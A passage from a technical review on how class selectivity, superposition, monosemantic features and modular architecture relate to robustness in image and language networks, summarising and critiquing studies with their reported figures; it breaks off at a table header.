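Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, used the same method to study robustness. For each value of α, they trained several copies of three networks from different random starting points. They then tested the copies on images with altered brightness or contrast, elastic distortion, noise and other corruptions, each at five levels of severity.

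Lowering selectivity made the networks more robust to these corruptions. ResNet18's mean accuracy across all corruptions and severities rose from 13.5 percent at α = 0 to 17 percent at α = −2, and lower selectivity helped with most individual corruptions in all three networks.

| Network | Training data | Copies per value of α | Corruption types on which lower selectivity helped |
|---|---|---|---|
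| ResNet18 | Tiny ImageNet | 20 | 15 of 15 |
| ResNet50 | Tiny ImageNet | 5 | 14 of 15 |
| ResNet20 | CIFAR10 | 20 | 14 of 19 |

Moderate penalties also raised ResNet18's accuracy on clean images, so some of its gain on corrupted images could simply reflect better classification overall. To control for this, Leavitt and Morcos divided accuracy on corrupted images by accuracy on clean ones, and the advantage of low selectivity remained. *Selectivity considered harmful* reports a best clean accuracy of 53.6 percent for ResNet18, which allows a rough check. Even if clean accuracy was that high at α = −2, the ratio would have risen from about 0.26 to 0.32.

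A workshop version of the study, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020), reports that this ratio improved on 12 of 15 corruption types for ResNet18 and 15 of 19 for ResNet20. It also reports that ResNet20's unadjusted accuracy improved on all 19 types, compared with 14 in the later paper. The exact count for that network is therefore uncertain, but accuracy improved on most types in both versions.

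The evidence that raising selectivity makes networks more brittle is weaker. ResNet18's accuracy on corrupted images stayed about level until α reached 1 and then fell, but the ratio did not show the same decline. In ResNet18 and ResNet20, the most selective networks appeared more robust by this measure. Leavitt and Morcos attribute this to a floor effect, because these networks had little accuracy left to lose. For ResNet50, the ratio and the unadjusted accuracy showed the same pattern.

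All of these accuracies are low, although 17 percent is far better than chance, which is 0.5 percent for 200 classes. A 3.5-point difference between networks this inaccurate may not hold for networks accurate enough to use.

### Adversarial images

Lower selectivity had the opposite effect with adversarial examples, making all three networks easier to fool. Leavitt and Morcos used two attacks that exploit the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every pixel once in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same in many small steps, recalculating the gradient each time.

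When the changes to the image were tiny, the less selective networks kept the advantage they had on clean images. As the attacks grew stronger, the order flipped, and the more selective networks kept more of their accuracy. The pattern was clear in ResNet18 and ResNet50 but less regular among the most selective versions of ResNet20, which were already poor classifiers. (One sentence in the paper describes the order the other way round, but the abstract and figure captions agree on this direction.)

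A network can also seem robust only because its gradients mislead the attacker, which is called gradient masking. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos created adversarial images using networks trained with α = 0 and tested the other networks on them. The highly selective networks again did better against strong attacks, so masking can't be the whole explanation.

However, the PGD attack was fairly mild. Each step changed a pixel by 0.0001, so the 40-step version that Leavitt and Morcos used in a later analysis could change a pixel by at most 0.004. Their stated limit was 16/255, or about 0.063. If both numbers use the same scale, the attack used only a small part of the allowed change, and a stronger attack might shrink the differences between networks.

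Leavitt and Morcos also tested whether training for robustness changes selectivity. AugMix, a method that trains on randomly altered mixtures of each image, lowered selectivity about as much as setting α to −0.1 or −0.2. Adversarial training on PGD images raised selectivity, and more PGD steps raised it further once they excluded units that had stopped responding altogether. They conclude that selectivity and robustness affect each other. The results fit that conclusion, but each training method changes many properties of a network at once, so something other than robustness may have changed the selectivity.

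### Why the two effects differ

A small change to the input could change the output more in low-selectivity networks than in highly selective ones. Leavitt and Morcos measured how strongly each unit reacted to small changes in the image. In highly selective networks this sensitivity varied a great deal from image to image and generally from unit to unit, while in less selective networks it was more uniform. An attacker can therefore count on changing the activations of most units in a low-selectivity network, whichever image the attack starts from.

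Leavitt and Morcos also counted how many independent directions they needed to account for 95 percent of the variation in a layer's activity. In early layers, the less selective networks used more directions, and disturbing the input changed their activity along more directions. Adversarial changes to the input affected more directions than ordinary corruptions did. This fits the earlier calculation in which an attacker who can push every unit does more harm to a signal spread over many units.

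The less selective networks' better performance on corrupted images is harder to explain, because their units were easier to disturb on average. Theory also predicts no benefit from spreading a signal if the noise is independent. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that ordinary corruptions often move activity in directions that don't affect the network's decision, while attacks are designed to move it in directions that do. They did not vary the number of dimensions separately from selectivity, so changes in the number of dimensions might accompany the changes in robustness without causing them.

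### Unfamiliar photographs and backgrounds

Selectivity made no clear difference to accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. Leavitt and Morcos tested 2,957 of its images, from the 74 classes it shares with Tiny ImageNet, and found similar accuracy at every value of α. The benefit on blurred or noisy images therefore did not extend to natural images that are difficult for other reasons.

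Theoretical work suggests that class-selective units could be fragile under covariate shift. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2024) analyzes two-layer networks trained to distinguish two classes. If a unit responds mainly to images of cows, training adjusts it mainly on those images, so its weights also pick up whatever else the images contain, such as grass. This happens even if grass is equally common in images of the other class. In a linear network, updates from the other class would cancel the effect, but a unit that is silent on that class's images gets no updates from them. If the background later changes, the unit's response to cows changes too. The proof covers only simple networks and data with a particular structure, so it identifies a possible weakness without showing how much it matters in ResNet18 or larger models.

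### Larger networks and transformers

Ranadive and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, applied the selectivity term to ResNet-50 on full ImageNet and measured learning and accuracy, but not robustness. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and then receded. A strong penalty on selectivity in those layers (α = −20) harmed the network if applied from the start of training, but a network penalized only after the first epoch performed almost as well as one without the penalty. Researchers repeating the robustness tests at this scale could therefore avoid much of the loss in clean accuracy by delaying the penalty.

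No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the selectivity and robustness experiment in transformers, the architecture of modern language models. In the closest training experiment, *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) reduced the correlation between activations, a different property from selectivity, while Llama models learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The models learned the preferences better. Yan and colleagues take this as evidence for encouraging monosemantic neurons, which each have a single meaning, and dispute the case for suppressing them in *Learning from Emergence* (Wang, Di and colleagues, 2023). But low correlation is only a rough proxy for monosemanticity, and better preference learning does not show that a model withstands disturbed inputs.

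Observational evidence also suggests that a network's average selectivity may be the wrong quantity to study in large models. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons with matching activity in independently trained models, including language models of up to 30 billion parameters. These shared neurons became more selective as models grew, while the others remained mixed. The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many shared ones. Average selectivity could therefore stay flat or fall while a growing group of neurons became more specialized. A penalty on the average would also treat both groups alike, although their effects on robustness might differ.

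### Class selectivity and single meanings

The selectivity index measures how a unit responds to the labels in a dataset, not whether the unit has one meaning. A unit that detects fur and responds equally to exactly half of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet would have a single meaning, but its index would be only about 0.34, close to ResNet18's ordinary average. A unit that responds equally to 20 unrelated classes, and to nothing else, would have an index of about 0.83 even though it would be polysemantic.

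Lowering the index could therefore remove units that merely duplicate the class labels and let more units detect fur, wheels or other parts shared by many classes. It could also make units harder to interpret. The experiments of Leavitt and Morcos do not distinguish these outcomes, and Morcos and colleagues had already cautioned that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features. The difference may also matter for robustness. *Beyond Interpretability* (2024) reports that single-meaning features were more robust than polysemantic ones to noise in the input images.

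## Experiments on superposition and single-meaning features

Some researchers have varied how much features overlap or how many meanings each unit has, which the selectivity experiments did not control. They mostly found that the networks that should be easier to interpret were also more robust. These results are the main evidence against a trade-off, although most come from toy networks or rely on indirect measures.

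### Attacks on toy networks

Elhage and colleagues ran the first such test on their toy networks. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how sparse the features were. For each feature, they limited attacks to a tenth of the size of an average input, calculated the one that would distort the feature's reading most, and recorded the worst result. Shi and colleagues report that vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed.

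Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the test to 30 networks that each compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. The networks ranged from one where every feature was active on every input to one where each feature was active 10 percent of the time. They used both the calculated attack and an ordinary gradient attack, again limited to 10 percent of the input's size. Under the calculated attack, vulnerability correlated with the number of features per dimension at about 0.99. The gradient attack showed the same trend, except for a dip in vulnerability where the networks had arranged their features in opposite pairs. When one feature in a pair is active, it makes the other's reading negative, which the ReLU sets to zero.

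Changing the sparsity also changed the inputs these networks received. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make their results understate the effect, because sparse inputs leave more ReLUs inactive, which blocks attacks.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled superposition by changing the network's size instead. Their networks received evidence for several classes, compressed it into a few dimensions and picked the class with the most evidence. Since the right answer is easy to recalculate, an attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer and left the right answer the same. Stevinson and colleagues proved that the most efficient attack from a source class *s* to a target class *t* changes each input *i* in proportion to

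$$\delta_i \;\propto\; v_i \cdot (w_t - w_s)$$

$v_i$ is the direction in which input *i* moves the hidden layer, and $w_s$ and $w_t$ are the directions along which the network reads classes *s* and *t*. If every class has its own dimension, the product is zero for all inputs except the evidence for *s* and *t*. An attacker who changes that evidence enough to flip the network's answer also changes the right answer. None of 1,000 attacks on such networks succeeded. If the directions overlap, evidence for unrelated classes also affects the decision, and an attacker can exploit that evidence. Attacks found by gradient methods closely matched the formula, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97.

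A network with three classes and two dimensions shows why the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. Suppose the network reads class 1 along the horizontal axis and class 2 along the vertical one. If the direction of class 3 lies halfway between them, its dot product with the class 2 direction minus the class 1 direction is zero, and evidence for class 3 is useless in an attack from class 1 to class 2. If class 3 instead points 45 degrees below the horizontal axis, the product is about −1.41, and the best attack changes the evidence for class 3 more than the evidence for class 1 or class 2.

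Stevinson and colleagues also measured accuracy under attack as they added classes:

| Size of the hidden layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

More classes make the task harder, but that can't explain the whole drop. Accuracy was 11.1 percent with eight classes in two dimensions, but 87.2 percent with ten classes in five dimensions. So overlap does cause vulnerability in toy networks.

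### Adversarial training and superposition

Gorton and Lewis also ran their experiment in reverse. They trained new toy networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, which made them more robust, and found that these networks stored fewer features per dimension. They then compared interference directly and found about twice as much, on average, in the ordinary networks.

This result leaves open whether the networks became robust because their features overlapped less. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) offers another explanation, based on a 2019 theory by Ilyas and colleagues. According to that theory, classifiers rely partly on non-robust features, patterns that predict the label but that a small change to the input can destroy. If adversarial training makes a network drop these features, the network has fewer features to store and needs less overlap. Elimadi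 gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones to stand in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels.

The design partly determines the outcome. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, so an attack 10 percent as large as a typical input measures about 1, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. Such an attack could swamp a weak feature even if that feature had its own dimension. Adversarial training may therefore reduce superposition as a by-product of discarding fragile features.

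To study a realistic network, Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different strengths. For a given number of active features, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition, since activations are easier to reconstruct when there are fewer features to separate. Attacks also activated more SAE features. In the last group of layers, the multi-step PGD attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by disturbing many overlapping features at once. The single-step FGSM attack raised it only to 128.

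Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet18 and observe the effect on robustness, so they could only change robustness and look for signs of superposition. Shi and colleagues add that reconstruction error may reflect other differences between the networks, which nobody has ruled out.

### How much superposition explains in larger networks

Stevinson and colleagues controlled superposition in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, by inserting a narrow layer just before its output. When that layer had only two dimensions, the ten image classes had to overlap heavily. An attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", following the pattern of overlap. Across attacks, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on uninvolved classes was 0.89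 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. The same trend appeared on three other image datasets and in two other architectures. Strong weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, produced a similar pattern without a narrow layer, because it made the network use fewer dimensions.

Reducing the overlap did not, however, make the vision transformer much harder to fool:

| Dimensions for ten classes | Clean images | Attacked images | Corrupted images |
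|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability does not come only from a lack of capacity, since accuracy on corrupted images rose along with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack barely changed. But the figures suggest that overlap in the final layer was not the main source of vulnerability either. The network with ten dimensions lost about 85 percent of its clean accuracy under attack, slightly more than the 80 percent lost by the network with two. Overlap in earlier layers may still matter, because the experiment did not control it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary.

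If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it everywhere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it does not. They trained an SAE on each network and calculated each feature's share of the total activity, $p_i$. From these shares they computed the number of effective features:

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

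Four equally active features give *F* = 4. If one of the four accounts for 97 percent of the activity and the others for 1 percent each, *F* is about 1.2. The measure of superposition is *F* divided by the number of units.

On image tasks with two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, in some cases to double the original number. On tasks with ten classes, it reduced the number by up to 60 percent. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrower ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features, while deep layers had up to four times their original number. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while one without it must drop some features.

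This does not directly contradict Gorton and Lewis. Their ResNet18 had to recognize ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so it presumably had less spare capacity. The two measures also capture different things, and *F* can rise when a network merely uses the same features more evenly. Bereska and colleagues recommend using *F* only to compare networks analyzed in the same way. Shi and colleagues judge that controlled examples connect overlap to vulnerability, but that nobody has shown how common this mechanism is in ordinary deep networks.

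Bereska and colleagues also found that dropout, which silences random units during training, cut the number of effective features in small networks by up to half. They suggest that a network trained this way stores each feature in several units to guard against damage, and so has room for fewer features. If so, this is the same tradeoff between redundancy and capacity that the sixteen-unit code illustrated earlier.

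### Whether robust networks are easier to read

Gorton and Lewis cite a 2019 finding by Engstrom and colleagues that adversarially trained image classifiers have neurons that match concepts people recognize. Reduced superposition would explain this, because features that do not overlap can each have their own neuron. But a network can become robust while its number of effective features grows, so having fewer features cannot be the whole explanation. Bereska and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may instead lead networks to use features closer to human concepts in place of shortcuts that mean nothing to people, but they did not test how well people could interpret the features.

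Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, looked for a similar effect in a language model. Starting from GPT-2 Small, Elimadi trained two copies on the same billion tokens. The ordinary copy was trained normally, and the robust copy was trained on a mixture of clean text and text whose internal word representations had been altered by an attack. After training, the attack raised the ordinary copy's loss by 1.64 and the robust copy's by 0.36.

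The robust copy was slightly easier for an SAE to describe, with a reconstruction error 2.65 percent lower than the ordinary copy's. The difference was larger on a task that involves completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to". On this task, 1,196 SAE features were active at the relevant words in the robust copy, compared with 1,612 in the ordinary copy.

Elimadi then measured how many of the model's 32,491 internal connections were needed to reproduce the behavior. The method keeps the connections that seem most important and gives the rest the values they would have if the two names were swapped. To preserve 70 percent of the model's preference for the correct name, the ordinary copy needed 512 connections and the robust copy 1,000. At 85 percent both needed 1,000, and at 95 percent the ordinary copy needed 16,000 and the robust copy only 2,000. Adversarial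 training therefore greatly reduced the number of connections needed to reproduce the behavior closely, but not the number needed to reproduce it roughly. Even 2,000 connections are a lot to examine, and the count does not show how well a person would understand them. The robust copy did worse on a second task, choosing a later year than the one in the prompt, where it scored 0.44 and the ordinary copy 0.67.

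### Single-meaning features and noisy data

The experiments in *Beyond Interpretability* mostly concern average-case robustness and learning from flawed data. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 without labels, by teaching it to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image. They then compared its ordinary features with two more monosemantic kinds. For one, they trained the network to produce only non-negative outputs, which leaves most outputs at zero and tends to tie each of the others to one class. For the other, they applied an SAE to the features of the ordinary network after training. They froze each set of features and trained a linear classifier on it, with a fixed share of the labels wrong.

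The results on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, were as follows:

| Wrong labels | Ordinary features | Non-negative features | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.7% | 66.2% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 62.3% | 59.7% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 48.1% | 45.9% |

With clean labels, the monosemantic features performed almost as well as the ordinary ones. With 90 percent of the labels wrong, the non-negative features scored 13.7 points higher than the ordinary ones. Models can still learn from such labels because the errors are spread over 99 classes, so the right label remains about 11 times as common as any single wrong one. On a second dataset, CIFAR-100, the non-negative features scored 1.7 points lower with clean labels and 9.2 points higher with 90 percent wrong.

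Wrong labels disrupt training, but the five kinds of robustness concern disturbances to a network already in use, so other tests fit those categories better. The researchers trained the classifiers on clean data and then tested them on images with random noise. Both monosemantic kinds were more accurate than the ordinary features, and their lead grew as the noise increased. Both also did better on sketches and on photographs redrawn in other styles, a form of covariate shift. When the researchers retrained the whole network on only a tenth of the labeled images, the non-negative version was 3.9 points more accurate on new images. It also fitted its training images less closely, which suggests less overfitting.

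Single meanings may not be the cause of these gains. Both methods also make the features sparse, and sparsity alone could stop a classifier from fitting noise. In a toy network with 40 features and 20 units, the researchers found that overlapping features worked better on clean data and worse on noisy data, which supports their explanation. Their theoretical argument is weaker. It compares a pure feature, $x_1$, with a mixed one, $x_1 - x_2$, using a score for how well each separates two classes:

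$$J = \frac{|\mu_0 - \mu_1|}{\sigma_0\,\sigma_1}$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the feature's averages in the two classes, and $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are its standard deviations. The mixed feature scores higher with clean labels, but the pure one overtakes it when at least a quarter of the labels are wrong. However, doubling a feature's values halves *J* without making any difference to a linear classifier. Squaring the numerator fixes this, and the mixed feature then scores higher at every level of label noise.

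The researchers also tried the idea on a language model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. They fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and with a variant that places ReLUs between those matrices. After training on film-review sentences, the variant was more accurate than ordinary LoRA (94.8 against 92.8 percent) and did less damage to the model's safety training. A classifier's average score for harmful responses, where lower is better, was 4.83 before fine-tuning, 7.90 after ordinary LoRA and 3.53 after the variant. With a dataset of general instructions, the scores were almost the same, at 6.12 and 6.04. The test was small, with one model and 5,000 training examples. The researchers also measured how many activations in the added parts were zero, which does not show that their features had single meanings.

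### Why the results on class selectivity differ

These experiments largely agree with Leavitt and Morcos's finding that more selective networks were harder to fool with adversarial attacks. The results conflict on average-case robustness, because lower selectivity made networks more accurate on corrupted images, but monosemantic features made them more accurate on noisy ones.

The type of disturbance explains little of this, because both groups tested images with added noise. The properties they measured do differ, but less than their names suggest. In *Beyond Interpretability*, a unit's score is the share of its activating images that belong to the most common class, so this measure also depends on labels. The fur detector described earlier would score 1 percent, and the unit that responds to 20 unrelated classes would score 5 percent, so this measure, like class selectivity, ranks the fur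 detector lower.

The more promising explanation is that the two groups changed different parts of the network. Leavitt and Morcos changed the loss so that hidden layers throughout the network learned different features. The SAE comparison changed only the features that the linear classifier received. The hidden layers were equally selective in both conditions, so the result cannot contradict a finding about hidden layers. The non-negative version is harder to reconcile with Leavitt and Morcos's finding because the non-negativity rule shaped the training of the whole network.

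Nobody appears to have tested this explanation by varying hidden-layer selectivity and the classifier's features in the same network. The vision transformer kept 85 to 87 percent of its clean accuracy on corrupted images however much the classes overlapped in its final layer, which suggests that overlap may matter little to average-case robustness. If the same holds for the ResNet-18 in *Beyond Interpretability*, its gains on noisy images probably came from sparsity or some other effect of the two methods rather than from reduced overlap.

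## Modular and monolithic networks compared on tasks of known structure

In theory, modules help a network handle new combinations of familiar elements, but only if the modules match the structure of the task. This is hard to test on ordinary photographs and text, because nobody knows what the right modules for them would be. Researchers therefore often build a task from parts they choose. They can then check whether a trained network has one module per part, and test it on combinations of parts they left out of training.

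Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, describe a task in which a network receives two numbers and a code that tells it whether to add or multiply them. The ideal modular network has one module that adds and one that multiplies. Results on such tasks may not carry over to problems that do not divide so neatly.

### New combinations of image corruptions

Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023), in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, studied compositional shift in image classifiers. They trained the classifiers on each original image and six copies, each with one corruption (changed contrast, blur, impulse noise, inverted colors, a 90-degree rotation or a swirl). The test images had two to six of these corruptions, applied in 160 different sequences. They ran the experiment on handwritten characters, the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and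 the faces of 388 people.

Mason and colleagues compared three approaches. A standard network learned from all seven versions together. Invariance training added a reward for giving all versions of an image the same internal representation. The modular system began with a network trained only on clean images, whose weights they then froze. For each corruption, they trained a small module that turned the activations from a corrupted image back into those from the clean one. To classify an image that was both blurred and inverted, they inserted the blur module and the inversion module.

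The modular system had the highest average accuracy in every comparison except faces with two corruptions, where invariance training did slightly better. In the other comparisons, invariance training was only slightly more accurate than standard training, and with five or six corruptions both of these methods rarely beat chance.

However, the modular system had more information than the other networks, which received only the image. Mason and colleagues chose its modules from the list of corruptions in each test image, and also used the order of the corruptions when two modules belonged at the same layer. Giving a monolithic network the same list as an extra input would show most directly how much this mattered, but the study does not include that test.

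Mason and colleagues also trained a separate image-cleaning network for each corruption and chained the right ones together in front of a classifier. This system used the same list of corruptions, yet it did relatively poorly on images with two or three corruptions and often beat every other method on images with more. Knowing the corruptions therefore does not guarantee good results, but a monolithic network given the list might still have closed much of the gap.

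The size of the advantage is also uncertain because the modular system's results varied widely between training runs. Mason and colleagues ran each experiment three times and reported one run, chosen for its teaching value. In another run, the modular system did much worse on faces. Most of the variation came from the automatic procedure that chose each module's layer. A module's position could barely affect accuracy on single corruptions but greatly affect it on combinations, so a developer who tested only on familiar corruptions could miss a bad position.

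### When every network knows which rule applies

The experiments of Mittal and colleagues avoid this imbalance, because every network receives the code that identifies the current rule. They trained about 20,000 models on tasks with 2 to 32 rules. Each modular network had as many modules as there were rules, and it combined their outputs in a weighted sum:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{m=1}^{R} p_m\,\hat{y}_m$$

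Here *R* is the number of modules, $\hat{y}_m$ is the output of module *m*, and $p_m$ is that module's share in the answer. In the ordinary modular network, the modules learned to set these shares. In an ideal version, Mittal and colleagues set the share to 1 for the module assigned to the current rule and to 0 for all others.

The ideal version usually did best, especially when there were many rules. The ordinary modular network beat the monolithic one in most comparisons, but often only slightly. With few rules, the monolithic network often did as well and sometimes better.

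The ordinary modular networks fell short of the ideal because they divided the work badly. Mittal and colleagues measured one form of this problem, called collapse, by looking at the least used module:

$$C = 1 - R\,\min_m p(m)$$

In this formula, *p*(*m*) is the average share of module *m* over the data. With four modules, *C* is 0 if each has a share of a quarter, and 1 if one has a share of zero, which leaves the other three to cover four rules. Collapse became worse as the number of rules grew, which is when good specialization would have helped most. A version that set the shares from the rule code alone did slightly better but had the same problem.

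So when all networks had the same information, learned modules helped modestly, and the large gains appeared only when the experimenters assigned the rules to modules. Mason and colleagues also assigned each corruption to its module by hand, so their results are better evidence of what a correct division of labor can achieve than of what a network will learn without help.

Mittal and colleagues describe their tests on shifted data as very simple. The tests used more widely spread numbers or longer sequences, not new combinations of rules, and performance on them often tracked performance on familiar data. Mittal and colleagues also generated unlimited new training examples, so their experiments could not show whether modules help when data are scarce.

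Patil, Taylor and Dovrolis (2025), in *How Can Knowledge of a Task’s Modular Structure Improve Generalization*, examined how much a designer needs to know about a task's structure, including when data are scarce. They compared networks ranging from a dense monolithic one to a hierarchy that used the same module wherever the same subfunction occurred. Reusing modules significantly improved learning efficiency and generalization, and made modular networks especially effective when data were scarce. This makes sense because a module used in four places in a task can learn from the data for all four, whereas four separate modules would each have to learn the same function from their own share.

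### Modules that emerge from noise

Designers of real systems seldom know the right modules in advance, so a method that finds them during training would be useful. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) presents one that works on simple tasks. The main task had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a different random curve of one input. A fully connected network can solve this task with four separate pathways, but ordinary training produced networks that mixed the inputs in early layers and unmixed them later.

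Qian and colleagues then added random noise to the units during training. Noise of a constant size did not produce modules. Noise that grew with a unit's activity produced four nearly separate pathways. To see why, suppose a unit has activity *h* and noise with a variance of σ²*h*². If the unit sends its signal through a connection of weight *w*, the noise adds σ²*w*²*h*² to the average squared error at the other end. Summing this harm over all connections gives a penalty that can replace the noise:

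$$L_{WA} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i,j} (W_\ell)_{ij}^2\,(h_\ell)_j^2$$

Here $(W_\ell)_{ij}$ is the weight from unit *j* in layer ℓ to unit *i* in the next layer, and $(h_\ell)_j$ is the activity of unit *j*. The penalty favors units that respond to only some of the inputs, which keeps overall activity low. If the noise has a constant size, the activity term drops out and only the sum of the squared weights remains. Rotating the signals among the units leaves that sum unchanged, so keeping the signals in separate units does not lower the penalty.

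In small networks, stronger noise produced clearer modules but also larger errors on the task. Strong noise also disrupts learning, so the larger errors do not prove that modular networks are inherently less accurate. Qian and colleagues developed the penalty partly to avoid this disruption.

A more serious limitation is the amount of data a network needs to discover that an output ignores a certain input. The training examples must be close enough together to show how the output changes in each direction. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples grows roughly as *D* × *m*^*D*, where *D* is the number of inputs and *m* is the number of examples needed for one input. If *m* is 10, four inputs require about 40,000 examples and eight require about 800 million. Their experiments also showed exponential growth. A network with the right pathways built in could need as few as 10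 examples, because each example would train all the pathways at once. Finding the modules, which the theorem of Boopathy and colleagues does not cover, may therefore be the step that needs the most data.

Once the modules had emerged, networks trained with the penalty were more robust to damage, in the form of noisy units, than networks trained with ordinary weight decay. Qian and colleagues explain that in a mixed network, the irrelevant inputs affect each output in ways that normally cancel out, and noise disrupts the cancellation. The advantage and the modules appeared at about the same amount of training data, which supports this explanation. But Qian and colleagues derived the penalty from the same kind of noise they used in the test, so some of the benefit may come from training against that noise rather than from modularity.

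### Networks built with separate pathways

Qian and colleagues also built modules into a network from the start and trained it without the noise or the special penalty. The network had to learn a bell-shaped function of two inputs:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{x_1^2 + x_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The training data covered only cases where the two inputs had the same sign, and the test covered cases where they had opposite signs. Every value of each input had occurred in training, so only the combinations were new.

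In the modular network, each input had its own pathway, and later layers combined the results. Its errors on the new combinations were nearly as small as on the familiar ones. Errors on the new combinations were much larger in a fully connected network and in a network that had the same bottleneck between early and later layers but did not separate the two inputs. The modular network's advantage therefore came from separating the inputs, not from the bottleneck. Qian and colleagues found the same pattern with functions built from random sine waves.

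The modular network was also easy to interpret. Qian and colleagues plotted the output of each pathway and found the curve $x^2$, apart from differences in scale and offset. The later layers had learned to add the two squares and convert the sum into the height of the bell. Anyone who looked at the plots could have predicted that the network would work for inputs of opposite sign.

Even with the right modules, the modular network learned a wrong function in two or three of 20 runs, one that fitted the training data as well as the right function did. In its simplest version, each pathway outputs $x^2$ with the sign of *x* attached, and the later layers discard the sign of the total. The result is correct when both inputs have the same sign. If the inputs are 0.5 and −0.5, the two pathway outputs cancel and the network outputs 1, although the correct value is about 0.37. Qian and colleagues'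 averages do not reflect these failures because they exclude the five highest and five lowest errors at each setting.

An observer who knew which curve to expect could spot this mistake without test data by plotting the pathways, because the faulty curve bends down on one side where the correct one bends up. In this example, modularity helped the network generalize in most runs and would also have made the failures easier to find, so legibility and robustness did not conflict.

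### Modular wiring without modular function

Béna and Goodman found that separate wiring need not produce separate functions. In their experiment, each of two groups of 100 neurons received an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one digit if both were even or both were odd, and the other digit otherwise. Each group could therefore specialize in its own digit and signal to the other group only whether that digit was even or odd.

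Béna and Goodman varied *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the groups that actually existed. For this network, the measure of structural modularity is

$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

They measured functional specialization in three ways. They retrained a small readout to see which digit each group could identify, looked for the weights the network needed to recognize each digit, and tested how much a group's activity changed when only the other group's digit changed. Specialization on the readout and activity measures began to rise only when *p* fell below 0.01, which means fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction and a *Q* above 0.49 (the maximum is 0.5). The weight measure rose earlier but stayed low until *Q* was about 0.4.

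In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) later looked for other conditions that affect specialization. Modules specialized more when they were small and had few connections between them. They specialized less when each received both digits. Strong correlation between the digits prevented specialization, because one digit then revealed much about the other. Specialization also changed over time as information passed between the modules, so a label that correctly describes a module at one moment may be wrong a few steps later.

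Qian and colleagues found another case in which a network's functions were not divided the way its wiring was. When the separate pathways in their network were only one layer deep, the shared layers after them sometimes performed part of the pathways' functions. Once the pathways were at least two layers deep, each learned its whole function. This result can be reconciled with the finding that modules specialize when resources are scarce if a module needs enough capacity for its own function but too little to take on its neighbor's. Nobody has shown that this balance is easy to find outside such small networks.

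### Specialization without reuse

Handling new combinations often requires a network to use the same function in several places. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, found that ordinary networks tend to specialize but rarely reuse what they have learned. They trained a network, froze its weights and searched for the smallest set that could still perform one part of the task. They could also delete this set and test what the rest of the network could do.

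One task was to calculate two sums, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, keeping only the last two digits of each. Since both sums require the same operation, a single adding module could have served for both. The feedforward network they tested had learned addition twice:

| Weights kept | Accuracy on *a* + *b* | Accuracy on *c* + *d* |
|---|---|---|
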